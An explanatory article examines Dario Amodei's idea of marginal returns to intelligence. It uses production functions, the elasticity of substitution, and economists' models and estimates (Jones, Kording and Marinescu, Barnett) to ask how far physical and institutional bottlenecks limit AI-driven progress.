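# Marginal returns to intelligence and the factors that limit AI-driven progress

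## Amodei's claim and the economic terms it uses

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress on a task that comes from a little more intelligence when everything else the task needs stays the same. Dario Amodei proposed the notion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to think about how much faster the world would change if a datacenter held millions of AI systems, each smarter than any living scientist. His educated guess was that progress would speed up greatly, perhaps tenfold in biology, but not without limit, because it also depends on other inputs that do not increase along with intelligence. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience. He also has a commercial stake in the answer as chief executive of Anthropic, which builds AI models, and he conceded in the essay that AI companies praising the benefits of AI can come across as propagandists.

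Amodei's argument assumes a system he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise. He means a model, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person working remotely can do, such as using a mouse and keyboard, searching the internet, watching and making videos, ordering materials and giving people instructions. It can carry out tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, which take in information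 and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The speed figure comes from the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The definition allows that the copies may have to wait for slow software or the slow physical world. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, also acts, which is easy to miss. He reports that when he talks about AI in biology, the most common misconception is that he means a tool for analyzing data. He means a system that designs experiments and directs robots or people to run them.

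In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and he set the timing aside to ask about the five to ten years after its arrival. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition unchanged. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he estimated that the "country of geniuses" was a few years away.

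### Two extremes and five limiting factors

Amodei places his view between two positions that he thinks are false. The first, often called the Singularity, holds that superior intelligence builds on itself and solves every scientific, engineering and practical problem within seconds or days. He replies that someone still has to build hardware and run experiments on living things, and that a country of geniuses would face those limits too. The second holds that real-world data or social obstacles already limit the pace of technology, so intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people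 would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act as well as analyze. This answer is weaker than his first, because it gives skeptics no reason to think the group would get far without new data or new institutions.

Amodei expects the truth to be a mixture that varies from task to task, and he uses an idea from economics to sort the tasks. Factors of production are the inputs needed to make something, such as labor, land and machines. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way and ask, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

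Extra intelligence can help a lot in some domains. In a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, Amodei gave chess and go as examples where the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high. A chess player needs nothing from outside the game, but a drug developer has to test drugs on cells and patients and then satisfy a regulator, and Amodei argued that such steps happen at a finite rate. In the interview, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better at these problems than 100 million geniuses. Another commenter objected that human minds differ greatly even though they all run on three pounds of tissue and 20 watts, which suggests that extra intelligence keeps helping well above the human range.

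What would hold the geniuses back? Amodei offers a list of five factors, and calls it a guess.

1. The speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and greater cleverness would not supply the measurements.
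3. Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, so that even an enormously better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments slow down things that work technically, as happened, in his view, with nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

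Amodei adds that some of these limits may loosen over a decade, because intelligence can be used to work on the limits themselves. Researchers might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore pictures other factors limiting intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though they never disappear completely and the laws of physics stay fixed. The open question for him is how fast this happens and in what order.

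Cowen quoted the planes-and-pilots passage approvingly in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. He agreed with much of the essay but said he expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and current legal and institutional constraints limit progress more than Amodei thinks they do. They use the same terms but disagree about how much the fourth item on the list matters, and neither put a number on it.

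### Production functions and the elasticity of substitution

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives the output that each combination of inputs can produce. For an air force, the inputs are planes and pilots, and the output might be flights per day. For a research program, the inputs would be intelligence, equipment, patients and so on, and the output would be discoveries. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Returns diminish if each further unit adds less than the one before.

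How quickly marginal returns diminish depends on whether the inputs can substitute for each other. Inputs that are needed together are complements, and inputs that can replace each other are substitutes. Most pairs fall somewhere between the two, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which John Hicks introduced in 1932. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing producer changes the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by one percent. If pilots' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of planes, and the air force responds by using about 5% more planes per pilot, σ is about 0.5. Inputs count as complements when σ is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes scarcer takes a growing share of total spending, because the producer cannot easily replace it.

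The CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution) builds in a σ that is the same at every scale and in every mix of inputs. For planes P and pilots L it reads:

Y = A · [a · P^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output and A is overall productivity. The weight on planes, a, is between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) can be any number up to 1 and determines σ. Textbooks distinguish three cases.

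- As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and the formula becomes Y = A · min(P, L). These are fixed proportions, also known as the Leontief function: one pilot per plane, and any surplus of either is useless.
- As ρ goes to 0, σ goes to 1 and the formula becomes Y = A · P^a · L^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas function. Extra pilots always help somewhat, for instance by flying the same planes in shifts.
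- At ρ = 1, σ is infinite and Y = A · [a · P + (1 − a) · L]. The inputs are perfect substitutes, and a pilot without a plane adds as much as a pilot with one. No air force works like this.

The table shows the difference when the air force keeps 10 planes and adds pilots, with A = 1 and a = ½. It gives flights per day and includes a column for σ = 0.5 between the first two cases.

| Pilots | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) |
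|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 100 | 505 |

The last three columns are within two flights of each other at 20 pilots but differ by a factor of 25 at 1,000. Doubling the air force's pilots would therefore reveal little about the effect of a hundredfold increase. Powerful AI is more like the hundredfold increase, since it means millions of copies, each many times faster than a person. Data on ordinary increases in research staff may fit several values of σ that give very different forecasts at that scale. The formula also assumes that σ stays the same at such extremes, which nobody has been able to check for intelligence.

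The table also shows that diminishing returns do not always put a limit on output. In the Cobb-Douglas column, the 11th pilot adds about 0.49 flights a day and the 41st about 0.25, but output keeps rising without limit as pilots are added. In the σ = 0.5 column, the 41st pilot adds only 0.08, and output never exceeds 20 however many pilots there are. Amodei's phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" fits both columns, but his conclusion that other factors will eventually limit what smarter AI can do requires a σ below 1, or something else with the same effect.

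Adding pilots also raises the value of an extra plane. At σ = 0.5, an 11th plane adds about half a flight a day when there are 10 pilots, and nearly two when there are 1,000. Likewise, a faster assay or a quicker clinical trial is worth more as intelligence increases.

Amodei gives no formula and no σ, and his own example fits his view slightly awkwardly. Read literally, planes and pilots belong in the first column, where pilots beyond the tenth add nothing, which is the pessimistic extreme he rejects. The optimistic extreme resembles the last column, where intelligence stands in for everything else, although the Singularity story also includes AI that improves itself. His "messy admixture" would put most tasks in between, each with a different σ. In these terms, his remark about timescales means either that σ is higher over ten years than over one, as researchers find methods that need less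 of the scarce input, or that the scarce input itself grows, as when somebody builds the accelerator. Which of these happens affects the forecast.

In a footnote, Amodei says the closest work he knows of in economics is on general purpose technologies and the intangible investments that complement them. A general purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy, as electricity and computers did. Intangible investments are spending on nonphysical assets such as software, training and new ways of organizing work. A firm that buys computers without making these investments gets little from them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has studied this, read a draft of Amodei's essay. The parallel works well for limits set by habits and institutions, but less well for the speed at which cells divide, which no firm can raise by investing more.

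Growth economists had come closer still seven years before the essay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modeled an economy's output as a CES combination of many tasks, with σ below 1, and let machines gradually take over the tasks. They call this a "weak link" production function because the tasks that do worst hold down the total. They tied it to the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while the slow ones grow. Growth may then depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". When Aghion and his coauthors applied the same reasoning to machines that produce new ideas, they found that weak links can prevent growth from exploding.

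## What counts as more intelligence

Economists can calculate the marginal return to pilots because they can count pilots, but intelligence has no such unit, and Amodei's definition does not supply one. In a footnote, he defines intelligence as "a general problem-solving capability that can be applied across diverse domains", including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that some researchers see it as a collection of separate abilities rather than a single one, and he leaves that debate for another time.

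Psychologists who favor a single ability point to the general factor, or g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Patrick Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, an international economic organization, reports that models in this tradition agree on a strong general factor, which accounts for 30 to 70% of the variance between people in any test score. That gives some support to ranking people by intelligence, but it does not measure how much more intelligent one person is than another. IQ has the same limitation. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, then place people by how unusual their results are. On this scale, fewer than one person in ten billion would have an IQ of 200. Only about eight billion people are alive, so the scale ends below the level of the systems Amodei has in mind.

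### Quality, number and speed

Amodei's definition of powerful AI combines how well each system thinks, how many copies there are and how fast they run. On a given task, one of these can be very valuable while the others add almost nothing.

If a thousand average chess players vote on each move against a champion, they will mostly choose whatever looks good to an average player, and adding another thousand will not change that. One of them may see the move a champion would play, but the others have no good way of telling that it is the best one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, with strong young players advising them.

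Running more copies helps more with a mathematical proof that no current mathematician can find, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing a proof, and three million have about a 95% chance. For this task, better thinking that raises the chance per attempt from one in a million to one in a thousand helps about as much as running a thousand times more copies. This equivalence breaks down if the proof needs a concept that none of the copies can form, since the chance per attempt is then zero. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them give far fewer than a million independent attempts.

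It can be hard to tell from a success alone whether an AI reasoned better or made more attempts. Noah Smith reports on his blog, Noahpinion, that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open mathematical problem. The model may have reasoned better than the mathematicians who had tried. But a disproof may need only one counterexample, so the model may instead have tried many more candidates than they could.

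Now suppose a hundred copies are waiting for one experiment. A cell culture takes 14 days to grow, and designing the next experiment takes a scientist 2 days, so each round lasts 16 days. Running the scientist's mind 100 times faster cuts the design work to about half an hour, but the round still lasts about 14 days. A hundred copies at normal speed do no better. A better scientist, however, may need fewer rounds. Amodei suggests in another footnote that AI could learn more from a first set of experiments and so narrow down the second. If the project needed five rounds, higher speed would cut it from 80 days to about 70, while a better scientist who needed only three rounds would finish in 48.

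Speed and number are also not quite interchangeable. One system running at 100 times normal speed can do the work of a hundred copies by switching between their tasks, but a hundred copies cannot speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

Economists can avoid some of these distinctions if they measure intelligence by what it produces. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones set out to quantify Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". He measures a machine by its output at a research task per unit of capital, and compares its output per dollar with a person's. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour and solves 30 math problems in that time, while a mathematician costs $50 an hour and solves 2. The machine then solves 10 problems per dollar and the mathematician 0.04, a ratio of 250 to 1.

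This unit suits a laboratory manager with a fixed budget. But it combines quality, speed and the cost of extra copies into one number. Unless the manager defines the task narrowly, a system that solves easy problems quickly can score the same as one that solves hard problems slowly. Jones also assumes that people can do every research task, even if less efficiently. The ratio is undefined for a proof that no mathematician can find, because human output per dollar is zero.

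Jones proposes to fill in such numbers from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. PaperBench, for example, splits the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade individually. But *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes a team that analyzed many benchmarks and found that they often test abilities they were not designed to test. The team also found that models have distinct patterns of strengths and weaknesses, which makes a single score for a model's intelligence hard to interpret.

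### Chollet's conversion ratio

AI researcher François Chollet thinks that definitions like Amodei's mistake the product of intelligence for the process. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the new tasks. If two systems have similar prior knowledge and experience, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working their way up to highways and snow. The teenager is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, even if the cars turn out to be safer drivers.

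In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes, Chollet added that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that the smartest people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using external tools.

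A simple case shows why such a bound could exist. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads in the long run. A competent statistician's estimate will typically be off by around 5 percentage points. A perfect reasoner who knew nothing else about the coin could do no better, because the 100 flips contain no more information. People disagree about whether much of science is like the coin, and nobody has measured in general how close human scientists are to the bound.

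Chess looks like a counterexample to Chollet's bound. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that people cannot learn to play as well as the best chess programs within the time limits of the game. Chollet could reply that chess programs examine far more positions per move than a person can, and that many learned from far more games than anyone could play, so their conversion ratio may be poor. That reply saves his bound but makes it matter less for Amodei's argument, which is about which problems get solved. By Amodei's definition, a program that beats every human player is better at chess, however many games it needed. Chollet's ratio matters most where data is hard to get, as in the cell culture example, where the scientist with the better ratio finishes in three rounds.

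Other critics accept parts of Chollet's view. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, one speaker doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency covers everything we intuitively mean by intelligence, but grants that it is one manifestation of it. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that no single number captures intelligence but finds the rest of Chollet's post mostly wrong.

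Smith had made a similar suggestion a year before Chollet's posts. He wrote that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch, perhaps because people are already near the maximum for that sort of judgment. He still expects AI to raise productivity a great deal. One reason is that companies can build more data centers, while birth rates limit the supply of human minds. Another is that AI could record and process the many small, unwritten tricks that factory workers know, like those behind the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. His last reason is that some parts of nature may follow patterns too complicated for any person to grasp but regular enough for a machine to use. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example.

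The first two reasons fit his premise that individual intelligence may reach a limit, since they rely on more copies and on a computer's speed and memory. The third fits less well, because a system that finds useful patterns nobody else can is solving problems better than people do, which is what Amodei means by being smarter. Smith says that if cloud laws are common, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computing tools can come close to AI's level in science.

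### Why "diminishing" depends on the scale

Many people who work on AI think a system's capability grows with the logarithm of its compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds about the same amount to the system's score. At a constant price for compute, a dollar added to a $1 billion training budget buys a hundredth as much capability as a dollar added to a $10 million budget. Cheaper chips and better algorithms offset some of this, but the capability gained per dollar still falls steeply.

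Returns measured in money or discoveries need not diminish, even if capability grows only with the logarithm of spending. If each tenfold increase in spending raises capability enough to open up work worth ten times as much, the system's value rises in proportion to spending. If each tenfold increase adds the same value instead, the last dollar of $1 billion in spending earns a hundredth as much as the last dollar of $10 million.

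The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady or exponential. In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. An engine that gains 400 points with each version therefore improves steadily in Elo points and exponentially in odds.

The table applies this to an imaginary series of AI systems. Scale 1 measures their intelligence with a productivity index that rises tenfold from each system to the next, and scale 2 counts the tenfold steps. In the first output column, output rises by one unit per step. The second column uses Jones's formula for the speed of research, assuming that machines account for a third of research spending, people keep doing the rest of the work, and the tasks are strong complements (σ = 0.5).

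| System | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Output with no ceiling | Output with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.68 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 3 | 2.04 |
| D | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 2.18 |
| E | 10,000 | 4 | 5 | 2.23 |

With no ceiling, returns diminish sharply on scale 1. The step from A to B adds 9 points of intelligence and one unit of output, while the step from D to E adds 9,000 points and also one unit of output. On scale 2, the same systems and outputs form a straight line. A third scale could make returns increase.

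Changing the scale of intelligence does not change the ceiling. In Jones's example, the speed of research never exceeds 2.25 times its starting value on either scale, even with infinitely productive machines. Using output itself as the measure of intelligence would make the last column linear too, but that scale would stop at 2.25. In general, if output is Y = f(I) and J = g(I) is any other scale that puts the systems in the same order, then Y = f(g⁻¹(J)). The curve's slope and bend can change, but it still reaches the same values and so has the same upper limit. Output also needs an agreed scale, but that is easier to find because people can count approved drugs or years of life.

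The phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" needs a unit of intelligence. Its meaning is clear for the number of copies and their speed, but not for quality until someone picks a scale. Amodei's main claim, that other factors eventually limit what smarter AI can do, does not need a unit. Neither does his estimate for biology, which measures progress by the years human scientists would have taken. He uses the phrase to explain why AI that improves AI will matter less than people might imagine. His reason is that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect, so he could make the same argument without the word "decreasing".

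The elasticity of substitution also requires a unit of intelligence, because it compares percentage changes. Studies that relate people's test scores to their earnings have a similar problem, since the shape of the curve depends on the unit used for the scores. Amodei's practical question, how much being smarter helps with a task, is easier to make measurable. A researcher can give two named systems the same laboratory and count how many rounds of experiments each needs.

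### Intelligence as an input and ideas as a product

An hour of a mathematician's time or an hour on a computer chip can go to only one problem. Economists call inputs like these rival, because using them in one place takes them away from another. Ideas are non-rival, so every laboratory in the world can use the gene-editing method CRISPR at the same time, although each needs its own cells, chemicals and staff. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this distinction in 1990.

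Ideas matter for growth because a method only has to be invented once. A company that doubles its machines and workers can roughly double its output with the methods it already has. If better ideas also double what each machine and worker produces, output rises fourfold. Adding more machines per worker raises output by less and less on its own, but a new idea benefits everyone who can use it, so its value grows with the size of the economy.

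Extra copies of an AI system add less in research than on a help desk, where each copy can serve a different customer. A copy that finds the same proof as another adds almost nothing, so millions of copies are useful in science only if they work on different problems or try different approaches.

A trained AI model is partly an idea, in that its developer pays for the training once and can then copy the file at almost no cost, though every running copy needs its own chips. This changes the calculation in the logarithmic view. Raising the training budget from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million for one step in capability, or $900 per copy across a million copies. Larger models usually cost more to run as well, and each running copy adds to that cost.

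Ideas also accumulate, so knowledge can keep growing even if the speed of research has a ceiling. A field that moves 2.25 times as fast is 12.5 years ahead of its old path after ten years and 50 years ahead after forty, provided that discoveries do not get harder to make. Jones includes a parameter that determines whether past progress makes the next advance easier or harder. He cites evidence on economic growth and on Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, and concludes that for outcomes like these a surge in AI would probably raise the growth rate more at first than in the long run.

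## Why a scarce complement puts a ceiling on output

An air force with ten planes could never make more than 20 flights a day at σ = 0.5, however many pilots it hired. The CES function puts a limit like this on output whenever σ is below 1 and one input stays fixed. To see where the limit lies, take two inputs, intelligence (I) and everything physical that the work needs (P), and leave out overall productivity:

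Y = [a · P^ρ + (1 − a) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so I^ρ gets smaller as I gets larger. If intelligence grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and output approaches a^(1/ρ) · P, a finite limit proportional to the physical input.

How far this limit lies above today's output depends on s, the share of total income that goes to intelligence at the start. Assume that each input earns the value of what its last unit adds. The physical input's share, 1 − s, then equals a · P^ρ / Y^ρ. Dividing the limit by today's output, and writing ρ in terms of σ, gives a short formula:

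Largest possible rise in output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The pilots started with half the income, so at σ = 0.5 the formula gives a factor of 2, or 20 flights instead of 10. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| σ | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 25 | about 3,800 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

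If intelligence has a share of 0.3, making it unlimited raises output by about 40% at σ = 0.5 and 25-fold at σ = 0.9, although economists would call the inputs complements in both cases. Knowing that intelligence needs physical inputs is therefore not enough to estimate how much it could achieve, which depends on how far σ lies below 1. A tenfold ceiling, which would match Amodei's guess for biology, would require a σ of about 0.87 at that share. If σ were lower, a laboratory with unchanged equipment and staff could not speed up tenfold, however clever its scientists became.

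Higher ceilings also take much more intelligence to approach. At σ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, ten times as much intelligence raises output by a factor of 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.43. At σ = 0.9, a million times as much intelligence raises output by a factor of only 11, when the maximum is 25. A hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output 3.2-fold at σ = 0.9 and 4-fold at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, so the ceiling makes little difference at that scale.

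The formula holds the quantity of the other input fixed, while Jones's calculation in effect holds the budget fixed. For his research example, with a machine share of one third and σ = 0.5, the formula therefore gives a ceiling of 1.5, lower than his 2.25. With a fixed budget, the money saved as machines get cheaper can hire more people for the remaining tasks, which raises the ceiling by another factor of 1.5.

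### Kording and Marinescu's two-sector economy

Neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labor economist Ioana Marinescu built this ceiling into a model of the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They wanted AI researchers who expect a singularity and economists who expect gradual growth to be able to argue about the model's parameters instead of outcomes.

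They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a body or someone's presence. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. The division comes from research on how brains and robots control movement. An effector is anything that acts on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator, and intelligence determines how well its owner uses it. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for general readers, they give the example of a baseball batter who, even with a perfect brain, would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast. They use the term "intelligence saturation" for the point where the gains from more intelligence level off.

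Three CES-type formulas make up the model, two for the sectors and one that combines them:

P = [α_P · K_P^ρ_P + (1 − α_P) · L_P^ρ_P]^(1/ρ_P)

I = [α_I^(1 − ρ_I) · K_I^ρ_I + (1 − α_I)^(1 − ρ_I) · L_I^ρ_I]^(θ/ρ_I)

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1 − τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K_P is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and K_I is AI capital, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. L_P and L_I are the workers in each sector, who move between sectors until wages are equal. α_I is the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over. Economists call this a nested CES function. Each level has its own σ, so AI can replace people easily within the intelligence sector even if the sector's output is a poor replacement for physical work.

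The exponent θ is a second source of diminishing returns. If it is below 1, doubling the AI capital and workers in the intelligence sector less than doubles that sector's output. This slows the growth of I but does not stop it, so θ alone puts no ceiling on the economy. The ceiling requires a negative ρ in the third formula, which means a σ below 1 between the two sectors.

Kording and Marinescu set that σ at 0.6, though they acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They use the middle of the range that the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labor an intelligence input. The comparison is loose, since factory workers supply physical effort as well as judgment.

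| Parameter | Baseline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ between the two sectors | 0.6 | Borrowed from capital and labor in US manufacturing |
| σ between capital and labor in physical work | 0.6 | Estimates for US manufacturing |
| σ between AI and labor in intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for how easily similar goods replace each other |
| Returns to scale in intelligence (θ) | 0.94 | Estimate for professional services |
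| Physical capital (K_P) | 1.38 | Matches 4.6 units per worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| Weight of capital in physical work (α_P) | 0.7 | Illustrative |
| Weight of the physical sector in output (τ) | 0.2 | Illustrative |
| AI capital (K_I) | 9 | Chosen to make AI abundant |

In the first set of simulations, they held both kinds of capital fixed and raised the automated share of intelligence tasks from zero to one. Output rose throughout. Wages rose at first, because plentiful intelligence made physical workers more productive, and later fell as displaced workers moved into physical jobs that had no more machines than before. Doubling physical capital raised peak wages. The rise and fall in wages should not be taken as a prediction, because they picked the two illustrative weights to show this shape. When they raised τ to 0.35, wages rose throughout.

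The second set of runs let AI capital keep growing during and after a five-year period in which AI took over all intelligence tasks. When AI capital doubled every six months, wages rose quickly and then leveled off. When it doubled every 24 months, wages rose more slowly and never fell. In a third run, with the slower doubling and σ raised to 1.33, wages fell before automation was complete and afterwards grew slowly without limit. AI keeps improving in all of these runs, but at σ = 0.6, with physical capital and the workforce held fixed, output and wages level off.

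If the two sectors are substitutes, the ceiling disappears. Easier substitution also leads to a larger rise in output during automation but lower wages near the end of it, because customers can replace the physical work that people still do with virtual products. Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists who make mild forecasts are in effect assuming that the sectors are complements, while AI researchers who make dramatic ones are in effect assuming that they are substitutes.

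They conclude that the economy faces "a significant but ultimately bounded transformation" in which rapid progress in AI does not fundamentally change how growth works. But the bound is very high in their baseline. Intelligence earns about three quarters of income before any automation, and with σ = 0.6 the ceiling formula gives a factor of about 8. Displaced workers who move into physical jobs then more than double physical output, so total output could reach about 18 times its starting value. This ceiling is also very sensitive to τ, for which they had no data. It is about 8 times the starting value at τ = 0.35 and nearly 50 times at τ = 0.1, the two alternatives they tried. At the top of their range for σ, about 0.9, it is millions of times the starting value, so it would not constrain output in practice.

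A reader of their article objected that AI could also expand the physical side by designing robots and the factories to make them. Their paper anticipates part of this objection. If robots took over much physical work, the two sectors could become a "human domain" and a "machine domain", and the same formulas would apply as long as some work remained for people. Restrepo (2025) considers the case where computing power can do all the work that growth depends on. In that case, output grows in line with computing power and has no lasting ceiling.

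### Estimates of σ

Matthew Barnett used a two-input CES function to reach a much larger forecast in *Consequences of automating remote work*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. He used a language model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labeled 34% of them as doable from home. He then assumed that AI would multiply the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 while robots lagged behind. At σ = 0.5, the US economy about doubles in size. The ceiling formula gives only a 1.5-fold increase for a 34% share, but Barnett also assumed that about half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person jobs, which raises the figure to about 1.9. At σ = 10, the economy grows more than tenfold, and roughly 300-fold at the top of his range. He thinks the high σ is more likely.

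Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, and GDP fell by about 9%. He argues that the fall would have been much worse if in-person and remote work were strong complements. Fitting the CES function to US data gave him a σ of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number. He also considered σ between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 estimates found most of them between 1 and 3, and perhaps 4 after correcting for publication bias. His low value of 0.5 came from studies of how people trade food against other goods, which he considered the most pessimistic comparison available.

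*Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about whether remote work could replace a bricklayer. Government stimulus also supported GDP that year. The comment adds that the food figure was closer to a guess than an estimate, and that studies of how industries buy from each other often find a σ close to zero, so 0.5 is not a safe lower bound.

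Barnett had already allowed for another reading of the pandemic, in which σ is low but people could have done a large share of work from home. He thought the choice between the two readings unimportant, because automating remote work would have a very large effect in either case. But the choice determines whether output has a ceiling. If 60% of work is remote, output can rise at most 2.5-fold when σ is 0.5, but without limit when σ is 10.

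The critic's more basic objection is that even a correct estimate of σ today can stop holding as one input grows. In one example, an economy has two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Consumers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace in-person work with remote work. At first, cheaper remote work mostly leads consumers to buy more accounting, so the economy as a whole looks very flexible, with a σ of about 10. As remote work becomes almost free, both firms spend nearly all their money on in-person work, and the economy's σ falls towards the low value inside the firms. If remote work makes up three quarters of accounting and a quarter of bricklaying, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level, even if remote work grows 1,000-fold. If accounting is 99% remote, output rises about 50-fold.

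The example is simple, and the critic chose its values to make the point, but it does explain how economists can correctly find a σ near zero within supply chains and well above 1 between broad groups of workers. It also undermines the pandemic as evidence about a thousandfold increase.

More recent work leans towards complements, but the question isn't settled. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set σ at 0.5 across tasks, a value that traces back to a single estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They report that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5. (Both papers involve Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who wrote about research.) These studies measure σ between occupations or between capital and labor, not between intelligence and the physical inputs it needs,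 so economists have to judge which pair is the closest match.

### The Manhattan Project and the value of a better idea

The ceiling is also low when s is small, even if σ is fairly high. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, relies on a small s in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 Korea Times column directed partly at Amodei's "country of geniuses". He argues that the United States already tried this when it gathered the world's leading physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb, and that most of the effort was elsewhere.

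His figures come from the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) put the project's total cost at $1.89 billion through 1945. Los Alamos accounted for $74 million, or 4%, while around 80% went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same breakdown, taken from a history of the Atomic Energy Commission, and lists another $70 million for research and development outside Los Alamos. Even including that, research comes to less than 8% of the total.

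If intelligence's share is 4%, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited intelligence at Los Alamos would have produced only about 4% more bombs from the same plants at σ = 0.5, and 44% more at σ = 0.9.

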